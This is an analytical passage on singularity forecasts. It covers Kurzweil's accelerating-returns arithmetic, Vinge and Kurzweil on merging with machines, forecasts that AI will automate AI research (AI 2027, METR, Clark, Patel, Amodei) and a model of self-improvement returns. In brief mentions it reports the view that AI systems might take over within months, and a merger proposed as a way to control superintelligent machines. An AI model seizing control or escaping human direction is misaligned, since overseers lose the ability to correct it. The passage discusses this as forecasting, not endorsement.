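The curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001 implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. He later put the actual increase at about 11,200 times, after inflation, and concluded that the world is on schedule. That increase works out at one doubling every sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported around 2000. The two sets of figures may not cover quite the same machines. Taken at face value, they support the claim that computing improves exponentially but count against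 the claim that the growth rate keeps rising.

### A century of progress in 25 years

Kurzweil applies the law to technology as a whole as well as to computers. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that people would see a century of progress, at the rate of 2001, in only 25 years. The sum goes like this:

| Calendar years | Rate compared with 2001 | Progress, in years at the 2001 rate |
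|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 2 times | 20 |
| Next 10 | 4 times | 40 |
| Next 5 | 8 times | 40 |
| **Total: 25** | | **100** |

Kurzweil's estimate of a century of progress in 25 years works only if the rate of progress doubles on the first day. If the rate rises smoothly and doubles every ten years, 25 years bring about 67 years of progress, and a century of progress takes about 30 years. His better-known claim that the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress apparently comes from the same shortcut. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate add up to 20,460 years of progress, while a smooth curve gives about 14,800.

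The doubling itself is harder to accept than these differences of detail. *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that doubling every ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year. Anything that has always grown at that rate gains as much in its latest decade as in all of earlier history. Humanity would therefore have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. The post called this absurd by any reasonable definition of progress.

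Kurzweil has a partial answer, because he claimed only that the rate was doubling every decade *now* and thought the acceleration had been slower in the past. But this doesn't help much with the twentieth century. In 2005 he estimated that the whole century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate doubled every decade, about half of that progress happened in the 1990s. The World Wide Web and that decade's other achievements would have to roughly equal everything from 1900 to 1990, including antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and Kurzweil gives no unit of progress that would let anyone check whether they do.

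### Why 2045?

None of these curves ever becomes infinite. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/10), which is finite for any t. The same is true of double exponential growth. Von Foerster's population equation, by contrast, reaches infinity at a specific date. Kurzweil says that growth rates will be extreme but finite, and he uses "singularity" as a metaphor.

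An exponential curve grows by the same proportion every year, so it has no point at which it turns steep. On an ordinary chart, the steep part is always near the right-hand edge, whichever year the chart ends in. Kurzweil, however, writes as if there were such a point. In 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the steep part in the early 2020s.

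The date can't come from the doubling of progress either. If the rate of progress doubled once a decade, it would be a little over twenty times as fast in 2045 as in 2001. To illustrate the singularity, Kurzweil imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than today's, thinking a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. At one doubling a decade, progress wouldn't reach that rate until the 2190s.

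Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks an amount of computing power, a billion times that of all human brains. In 2005 he estimated that one brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. He has used a round figure of ten billion brains for the human race, which gives 10^26 calculations a second, and a billion times that is 10^35. He could have chosen a different multiple. He believed that information technology doubled in power every year, so a thousandfold increase would take ten years. Choosing a million times all human intelligence would have made his date about 2035, and choosing a trillion times would have made it about 2055.

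*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, makes much the same complaint. It finds no clear reason why a particular event should happen at a billion times human intelligence, though the figure might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. It also finds it unclear why Kurzweil's predictions for the early 2030s wouldn't already amount to a profound transformation.

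I. J. Good's reasoning raises a question about the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 in Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a computer that reached human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it". Machines that surpassed the best humans in most fields in 2029 would presumably be good at designing computers, yet his trend in computing continues unchanged after that date. He can reply that his law of accelerating returns already accounts for the help each generation of computers gives to the next. But so far that help has gone to human engineers, who still did the thinking. Yudkowsky was referring to this sort of conflict when he said that the strong claims about acceleration and explosion don't fit together.

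### Milestones, S-curves and software

Kurzweil's longest trend goes back to the origin of life. He plotted how long ago each major event in biology and technology happened against the time until the next. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer.

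Critics can object that Kurzweil chose the events himself. He replied with fifteen lists of milestones, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, that show the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the entries into 28 clusters, which also showed the trend.

This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but everyone who made those lists lived in modern times and knew more about recent events than remote ones. Combining the lists removes their disagreements but not any bias they share. (Two of the fifteen were by Modis himself.) The shape of the line is suspicious too. In both examples above, the gap is about half the time that then remained until Kurzweil wrote. If gaps always shrink in proportion to the time remaining, they reach zero when someone draws the chart, so a Victorian with a good list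 of Victorian inventions would have seen the same acceleration towards the Victorian era.

The usual objection to exponential trends is that they end. Rabbits that reach a new country multiply until they run out of food and space, so their numbers follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then leveling off. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows this pattern, and he predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019. But he thinks that new methods replace old ones, so that a series of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next in computing. He also argued that technology as a whole doesn't depend on a fixed resource, as rabbits depend on food, because it grows through better tools and human ingenuity. He didn't expect the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain it in this century.

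The history of computing gives him some support, since computing had already changed methods four times when he wrote. However, those changes don't guarantee a fifth, and nothing in the law ensures that the next method will be ready when the current one reaches its limits.

Vinge came to think that the best argument against his own forecast was that hardware isn't intelligence. Kurzweil also granted that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he proposed copying the software from the brain. Scientists would scan brains in increasing detail, eventually with billions of blood-cell-sized robots travelling through the capillaries, and engineers would turn the findings into programs. He thought the brain's design would be manageable because the genome that specifies it contains only about a hundred million bytes once repetitions are removed. That figure covers only the instructions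 for growing a brain, and he acknowledged that experience makes the finished organ more than ten million times as complex. In 2005 he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

AI developers mostly didn't copy the brain. GPT-4 and Gemini, which Kurzweil cites as progress in 2024, learned from enormous amounts of text. In 2001 he had also suggested having computers read all of the world's literature, but he found copying the brain more compelling. He was right that software would not hold AI back for long, but mostly wrong about how developers would create it.

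His mistake matters more for his 2045 forecast than for his 2029 one. If engineers had built AI by working out how the brain operates, they would also have learned a great deal about connecting brains to computers. As it is, they can build a very capable AI and still have little idea how to connect it to a person's neocortex.

### Merging with the machines

The merger Kurzweil predicts is a form of what Vinge called intelligence amplification. Vinge wrote about it at length in 1993, and he thought it was an easier route than pure AI. Kahn mistakenly presents the merger as Kurzweil's addition to Vinge's idea.

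Vinge proposed starting with modest projects, such as admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this use of the internet might lead to the singularity before anything else did. His first use for direct links to the brain was medical. A connection of only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

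Vinge wrote that the link would be much harder to achieve if it had to add to the brain's existing pathways. Simply putting a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it", he wrote. He suggested that the grid might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. Kurzweil's merger requires the kind of link that Vinge considered hardest, because Kurzweil wants to add new layers to adult brains.

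Brain-computer interfaces in 2026 were a long way from that. Experimental implants, including those of Musk's company Neuralink, had allowed some people with paralysis to control a computer by thinking about moving, and researchers had turned brain signals into speech for people who could no longer talk. These implants restored lost abilities, as Vinge's link for stroke patients would have done. No company had publicly shown an implant that made a healthy person more intelligent. The blood-cell-sized robots, which Kurzweil expected by about 2030, did not exist. In 2024 he claimed only that people were "gaining the ability" to connect computers to brains directly, and predicted that simple interfaces would affect daily life in the coming decade as smartphones do now. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) describes him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on brain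 interfaces, so he has an interest in the matter.

Musk and Altman want a merger for a more defensive reason. According to Kahn, both have said that humans will eventually need to merge with machines, because they see it as the only hope of controlling superintelligent ones. People who can't keep up with such machines from outside might be able to do so by becoming part of them.

Kurzweil's timetable is awkward for this argument. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes a passage from the 2024 book in which people build the crucial interfaces around 2045 "aided by superhuman AI". The superhuman machines therefore come before the merger and must already be cooperative enough to help with it, so the merger can't be what first brings them under control. Even afterwards, it's unclear how much of the control would be human. Kurzweil describes biological intelligence as essentially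 fixed, while the artificial part of the mind keeps growing. When the artificial part has a million times the capacity of the biological part, the original brain may have little influence over what the mind does.

Some philosophers doubt that a person would survive merging with machines. Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people might unknowingly end their lives this way.

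Kurzweil had worried about the same thing in 2001. He imagined surgeons scanning his brain, making a perfect copy and then offering to destroy the original. He would refuse, because the copy would be someone else. He then imagined them replacing his neurons a few at a time. He would feel like himself after every operation, and his friends would agree, but the result would be the same as in the first case, with a new Ray in place of the old one. He answered that our bodies replace their particles all the time anyway. That is more reassuring about replacement than about enhancement, because a millionfold increase in intelligence would change a person far more than new particles do.

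Vinge thought that even success would bring a problem. He argued that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing. He wondered what kinship such a being could feel with the person it had once been.

Vinge was also less sure than Musk and Altman that merging would be safe. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would offer a clearly safer way to the singularity, but he admitted that he hadn't found one. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge was more troubled that enhanced humans would still have instincts shaped by millions of years of evolution, which taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human with "a kernel based on fang and talon",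 but he gave no reason to expect that its builders would make it so.

Despite these fears, Vinge put the merger at the centre of his best case. If people could have whatever singularity they liked, he wrote, they would ask "that humans themselves would become their own successors". He hoped that those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Kurzweil expects something very similar. In 2001 he wrote that superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to biological humans, and would need only a trivial part of their powers to serve them.

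Kurzweil and Vinge describe almost the same good outcome, but Kurzweil predicts it will happen. He believes that humans will become the superhuman minds and that civilization will stay human throughout. Vinge regarded this as one route among several and the best result to hope for, and he thought that machines that had never been human might reach superhuman intelligence first.

In 2026 Kurzweil went further, telling Fortune that people had already put language and purpose into machines and that this was "a way of us expanding who we are", since the machines "did not come from Mars". If machines count as human because humans made them, superhuman minds will be human even if nobody ever connects a brain to one. Vinge would not have found that reassuring, because the machine he warned about was also made by humans.

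## Forecasts that AI will take over AI research

Kurzweil expects machines to surpass the best humans in most fields by 2029, and he expects his trend in computing to continue much as before after that. Since 2024, another group of forecasters has argued that the trend would break because machines would take over AI research. They think this would cause the other changes they predict, and most of them expect AI research to be automated before 2030.

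An AI company can improve its systems by using more computing power ("compute") or by finding better algorithms and data, which produce a more capable system from the same compute. A new chip takes years to reach data centres in large numbers, but a better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once. These forecasters therefore expect the feedback to work mainly through software.

### Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers

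Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He considered AGI plausible by 2027 and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. The step from one to the other, in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, goes roughly like this:

1. AGI arrives about four years after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.
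2. By then companies have enough chips to run many millions of copies of it, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, and soon at ten times human speed or more.
3. The copies can't walk around an office or make coffee, but they can do machine-learning research on a computer.
4. A leading laboratory that used to have a few hundred researchers now has more than 100,000 times as many, and they work day and night on better algorithms.

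Aschenbrenner thought that this workforce could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. He assumed only a tenfold speed-up from 100,000 times the staff, which allowed for an enormous amount of wasted effort. That allowance addresses the obvious objection that the new researchers would all have to run their experiments on the same chips. His forecast lacked an account of the stages in between, with a speed for each.

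### The AI 2027 sequence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published a scenario in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate its research during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which people slow it down.

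The title misled many readers. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave the event an even chance) were somewhat later. This can happen when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

The companion piece *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) takes the first milestone as given and estimates how long the remaining milestones would take if the company never increased its training compute.

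The first milestone is a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, and 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5 per cent of its compute. At this stage, people still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher can also make those decisions as well as the best human, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at the job than any human, and an artificial superintelligence is vastly better at every cognitive task.

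| Milestone | Median forecast | Date in the story | Speed-up of software research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
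| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

A speed-up of 5 means one week of research with AI improves the algorithms as much as five weeks without it. To get a date, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the human time by the speed-up, which rises as the research progresses. For example, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. Their simulation, which raises the speed gradually from the first figure to the second, gave a median of nearly four months.

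The table's estimates of how long humans would need add up to 118 years, but the forecast has the work done in thirteen months. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the same work would take about 24 years and end around 2050. The explosion therefore depends on the later speed-ups, which would come from machines that nobody has built.

#### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the programming itself about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They estimated the gain from each way of using the extra programming:

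- putting most of the compute behind one urgent project at a time (1.5 to 3 times)
- running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times)
- wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2 times)
- designing more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times)

They took off a little because identical copies share the same blind spots. Together the estimates gave 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and turned to surveys. They estimated that if everyone at the company worked 30 times faster, research would speed up only about 7 times, because each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, again with a deduction for lack of diversity, and got 26. Another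 survey, of five current or former employees of AI companies, led to 24 after some adjustments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25.

This figure is modest, given that 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers make 900 times the labour. But the evidence for it is thin. The estimate of how much a shortage of compute slows people down came partly from a poll of six AI safety researchers, and the estimate of the value of having only the best staff came from eight of the forecasters' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the first method was wrong by a factor of about 17 for the researcher, it's hard to be confident in its figure of 5 for the coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the limitations of their estimate.

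They also had to guess which research skills a superhuman coder would still lack. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, because people have a poor record of predicting which skills will be hard to automate. They gave a 55 per cent chance that better training exercises would supply the missing skills, and a 30 per cent chance that supplying them would require solving a scientific problem that would take humans several years.

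The 19 years for the next step come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years of human research lead to a machine as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more lead to one as good as its best. Total effort therefore grows from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. They defined the superintelligent researcher as a step twice as large, and assumed that each doubling of effort buys the same proportional gain in ability. Total effort must then grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over:

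15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the answer would be 60 years. A small change in a guess about the human range produces a large change in the estimates beyond it, and the uncertainty keeps growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it 80 per cent likely that the last step would take between 2.4 and a million years of human work. Their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which is a much weaker claim than "April 2028". In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

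### Out to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project at first moved its dates later. Eli Lifland lengthened his own timeline in May 2025 after feedback, as he notes in the group's *Timelines Forecast*. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI systems that could do only part of the work. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a report in The Guardian, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The group shortened its timelines slightly in a summer 2026 update.

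On November 10, 2026, the group returned its forecast to 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive that year. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

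They changed their minds mostly because of a report by METR, an independent organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the report. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the fictional OpenBrain. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

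Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the new trend. The simple methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The agreement between these dates carries limited weight because several of the methods use figures from the same company, and the full model's date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. The group published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

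The definition of the milestone had also changed. In 2025, a superhuman researcher had to be 30 times as fast as the best human and 30 times as numerous. By November 2026, the milestone was roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could replace them with the best in the world. The two definitions may describe similar systems, but a system could meet the second without being 30 times faster at everything, so the old and new dates aren't strictly comparable.

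Others reacted to the METR report with more caution or more alarm. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He complained that people should have revised their views months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about their own progress. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. By November 19 the news had reached the trade press for US government staff. Croxton (2026) reported there, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

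The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these forecasters are measuring the wrong thing. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario had projected. Naam's data came from OpenAI and Google, while METR's came from Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

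### Clark's odds and OpenAI's target

Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a forecast that is easier to check. In *Automating AI Research*, posted on May 4, 2026, he gave a 60 per cent or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30 per cent. Clark said he held this view reluctantly because its implications were so large.

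He based it mainly on trends in benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. One of these, SWE-Bench, tests whether AI can solve real programming problems. High scores show that AI can do many parts of AI research. They are weaker evidence that it could do the whole job, which also requires choosing the problems, noticing when a result makes no sense and deciding what to try next.

Clark's event is also narrower than a takeoff, because an AI system could build a successor that is only slightly better and that might fail to improve on itself. Clark seems to doubt that progress would stop there. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes him as expecting the world to "cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Vinge's conclusion was similar, but he based it on the arrival of greater minds, while Clark bases his on a change in who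 does the research.

OpenAI has set a target rather than made a forecast. Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail. OpenAI has not given a probability of meeting that date. By November 2026, according to The Indian Express, it was calling its progress towards the target "strong". OpenAI also decides what counts as an automated researcher, so it could announce success without having a system that meets Clark's standard.

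### Patel and the step to every other job

Automating AI research would directly affect one occupation. A singularity in Vinge's sense also requires the resulting machines to surpass people at everything else, or at least at enough to drive progress in their place. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long technical interviews with AI researchers, has given the step from automated research to these broader abilities more attention than most.

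Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes the event he has in mind, which is AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In a video essay of November 13, 2026, which Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, reported, he said that AI researchers as good as the best humans were a couple of years away at most, and possibly only months. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defended the argument:

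1. AI in 2026 is worse than people at almost everything, but it can match or beat them where a computer can check the results.
2. AI research is full of such checks. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, for instance, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.
3. AI therefore becomes very good at AI research while it is still poor at most other work.
4. These narrow researchers make as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
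5. Within about a year the result is a system as generally capable as a human, which then rapidly becomes better than humans at everything.

Patel had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI systems were less useful at work than people thought, because they couldn't learn as humans do. He still says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor. He now thinks that automated researchers could invent the missing ability.

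Patel assumes a fairly modest speed-up. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so his forecast requires about six years of progress in one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman AI researcher would make software progress 25 times faster. Since about half of recent AI progress came from more compute, they estimate that overall progress would be about 12 times faster. Patel's forecast needs only about half that speed-up.

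His critics mostly attack the second step. One of them, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of making AGI is turning vague ideas of ability into measures that a system can't cheat. Improving the score on a good measure is easier, though researchers also need data and practice tasks to do it. Patel replied that general improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images too.

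He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. This work requires expertise only in machine learning, so an automated AI researcher could do it too, and the finding does little to support his critics.

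That shows how AI got better at predicting text, but not that a machine can learn every other job this way. As Transformer explains, artificial data works well in mathematics and programming because it is easier to check an answer than to find one. A company can generate a million problems, keep the solutions that pass, and train the next model on them. It can't do the same for a difficult negotiation, where nobody knows for years whether the deal was a good one. To learn such work, AI would need to get far more out of each of the few examples that exist, which would probably take new methods.

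Everyone in this dispute can accept that AI might soon automate its own research, but they disagree about whether automated researchers would find those new methods within months, as Patel expects, or spend years waiting for data from the real world.

### A job in place of a chip

Vinge based his dates for the singularity on the trend in computer hardware and left open how anyone would write the software. The forecasters of 2024 to 2026 base theirs on when they expect AI to automate AI research.

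This lets them explain why greater-than-human machines should follow "soon after" human-equivalent ones, which Vinge said very little about. A machine that equals the best AI researchers can immediately start designing its successor. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people at everything, but Patel and the AI Futures Project think skill at designing AI would be enough to begin with, even without general intelligence.

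The change also makes these forecasts less dependent on better chips than Vinge's was. His timetable would have failed if hardware had stopped improving in the 1990s. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that AI would reach superintelligence in about a year even with no increase in training compute.

That requires a lot of room for better software on existing hardware. In Vinge's half-serious law, hardware sets a ceiling on how effective software can be, so research on the same hardware can only bring software closer to that ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe the ceiling is very high. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could make at least a thousand times as much progress as top humans just by choosing better experiments. They point out that the best researchers are much more productive than average ones, with no sharp falling-off at the top, and see no reason to think humans are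 near the limit. Their guess is reasonable, but it is based on differences among people, and we can't infer from those how far ability extends beyond humans.

The automation of AI research is also harder to date than progress in hardware. In 1993 Vinge could look up how fast computers were improving and extrapolate. No comparable record exists for the automation of a scientific profession, and a single skill that is hard to automate could delay the whole process. That may be why the AI Futures Project moved its dates by years in both directions within nineteen months, while Vinge never changed the window he predicted.

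### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to use a computer as a remote worker does and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He wrote that a company could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

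Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Anthropic later predicted it by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* used Amodei's definition to make that prediction precise enough to test, then argued that it was unlikely to come true. In February 2026, according to thezvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei was 90 per cent confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years and expected it within a few, possibly that year.

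Most of what these forecasts describe is weak superhumanity, Vinge's term for a human-like mind that only runs faster. At 100 times human speed, a genius would do a century of thinking in a year, and a million of them would do a million centuries of thinking, but people could in principle check any single piece of the work.

The picture goes a little further in two ways. No human has been a leading expert in most fields at once, and a mind that knew biology, mathematics and engineering equally well might notice connections that a committee of specialists would miss. The geniuses can also copy themselves, an ability that Vinge associated with strong superhumanity, in which minds differ from ours in kind. But he also expected such minds to merge parts of themselves, and a country of separate geniuses who message each other is still organized much like a human one.

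In the same essay, Amodei predicted that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments take time, cells grow at their own pace and institutions move slowly. Much of the progress he predicted could happen under human direction.

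But if the geniuses worked on AI, a million of them could spend centuries of subjective time trying out other designs for a mind. This is the most plausible way from weak to strong superhumanity. AI 2027 describes it in some detail, as a sequence that goes from a superhuman researcher, which has human skill but works faster and in greater numbers, to a superintelligent researcher, which has skill that no human has.

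Even so, Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that extra skill on a human scale. They define artificial superintelligence as being twice as far above the best professional in each field as the best is above the average one. Such a machine would surely drive progress if people let it, but it could still be, in Vinge's sense, only an extraordinarily good human. Similarly, a dog twice as far above the cleverest dog as the cleverest is above the average might still not understand what a book is for.

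## Whether self-improving AI research can sustain itself

I. J. Good, Vinge and the forecasters of the 2020s all assume that better minds can build still better minds, and that each round takes less time. That assumption could be wrong even if AI does take over AI research. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. If the remaining ones get harder faster than the machines get better, progress will slow down even when humans no longer delay it.

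### A model of the loop

Suppose a company stops buying chips, keeps the ones it has, and hands all its research to AI. Let A be the level of its software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. Let C be all the research ever done on that software. The model is

A = C^r

where r is a constant that measures how well research pays. If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, the company needs four times as much research to make the software twice as good. The time each doubling takes follows in four steps:

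1. To double A, the company has to multiply C by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Meanwhile A has doubled, so the company does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for all five |
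|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15½ years |

If r is 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. As with von Foerster's population equation, the model stops applying at some point, because software on a fixed set of chips must have some limit.

Vinge's runaway requires an r above 1, so that each step takes less time than the last. At exactly 1, the software improves exponentially, which is fast but not a runaway. Below 1, the loop slows down, but it could still produce superhuman minds. Even at 0.5, the software becomes eight times as good in three and a half years, which might be enough for a mind more intelligent than any human, and a real company would also keep buying chips. Such a mind would meet Vinge's first description of the singularity, superhumanity, without the runaway.

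### When ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad bases much of his case against the singularity on diminishing returns. One of his examples is the chip industry, where the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling transistor density took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

A self-improvement loop could survive a decline like that. Transistor density doubled roughly every two years, or about twenty times in that period, and each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. In the model, a loop keeps accelerating as long as each doubling needs less than twice the research of the last. The chip industry's record corresponds to an r of about 5. Chip progress did not keep accelerating because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of engineers. Whether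 doubling the software really doubles the research is harder to establish than whether a loop can survive diminishing returns.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly fixed number of points to a chess program's rating, much as in Vinge's half-serious law about software. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how much each point adds to research productivity. If every extra point on some scale of ability makes an AI researcher 10 per cent more productive, a steady rise in points makes that productivity grow exponentially.

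### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They used one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so efficiency triples. The leading companies' staff and their chips for experiments had also been roughly tripling each year. This gives an r of about 1, the border between a loop that speeds up and one that slows down.

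The result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress goes into it. Cunningham and colleagues list several others, and the same division turns them into very different values of r:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r, if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | first stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | first stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
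| 3.5 times | the whole process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | the whole process | 2.1 |

The loop in the first row quickly dies out. In the last row, each doubling takes about 70 per cent as long as the one before, so the loop sustains itself and keeps accelerating.

 

Two papers from the research group Forethought lean towards the higher values. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. The two papers aren't independent, since Davidson and Houlden acknowledge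 that both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

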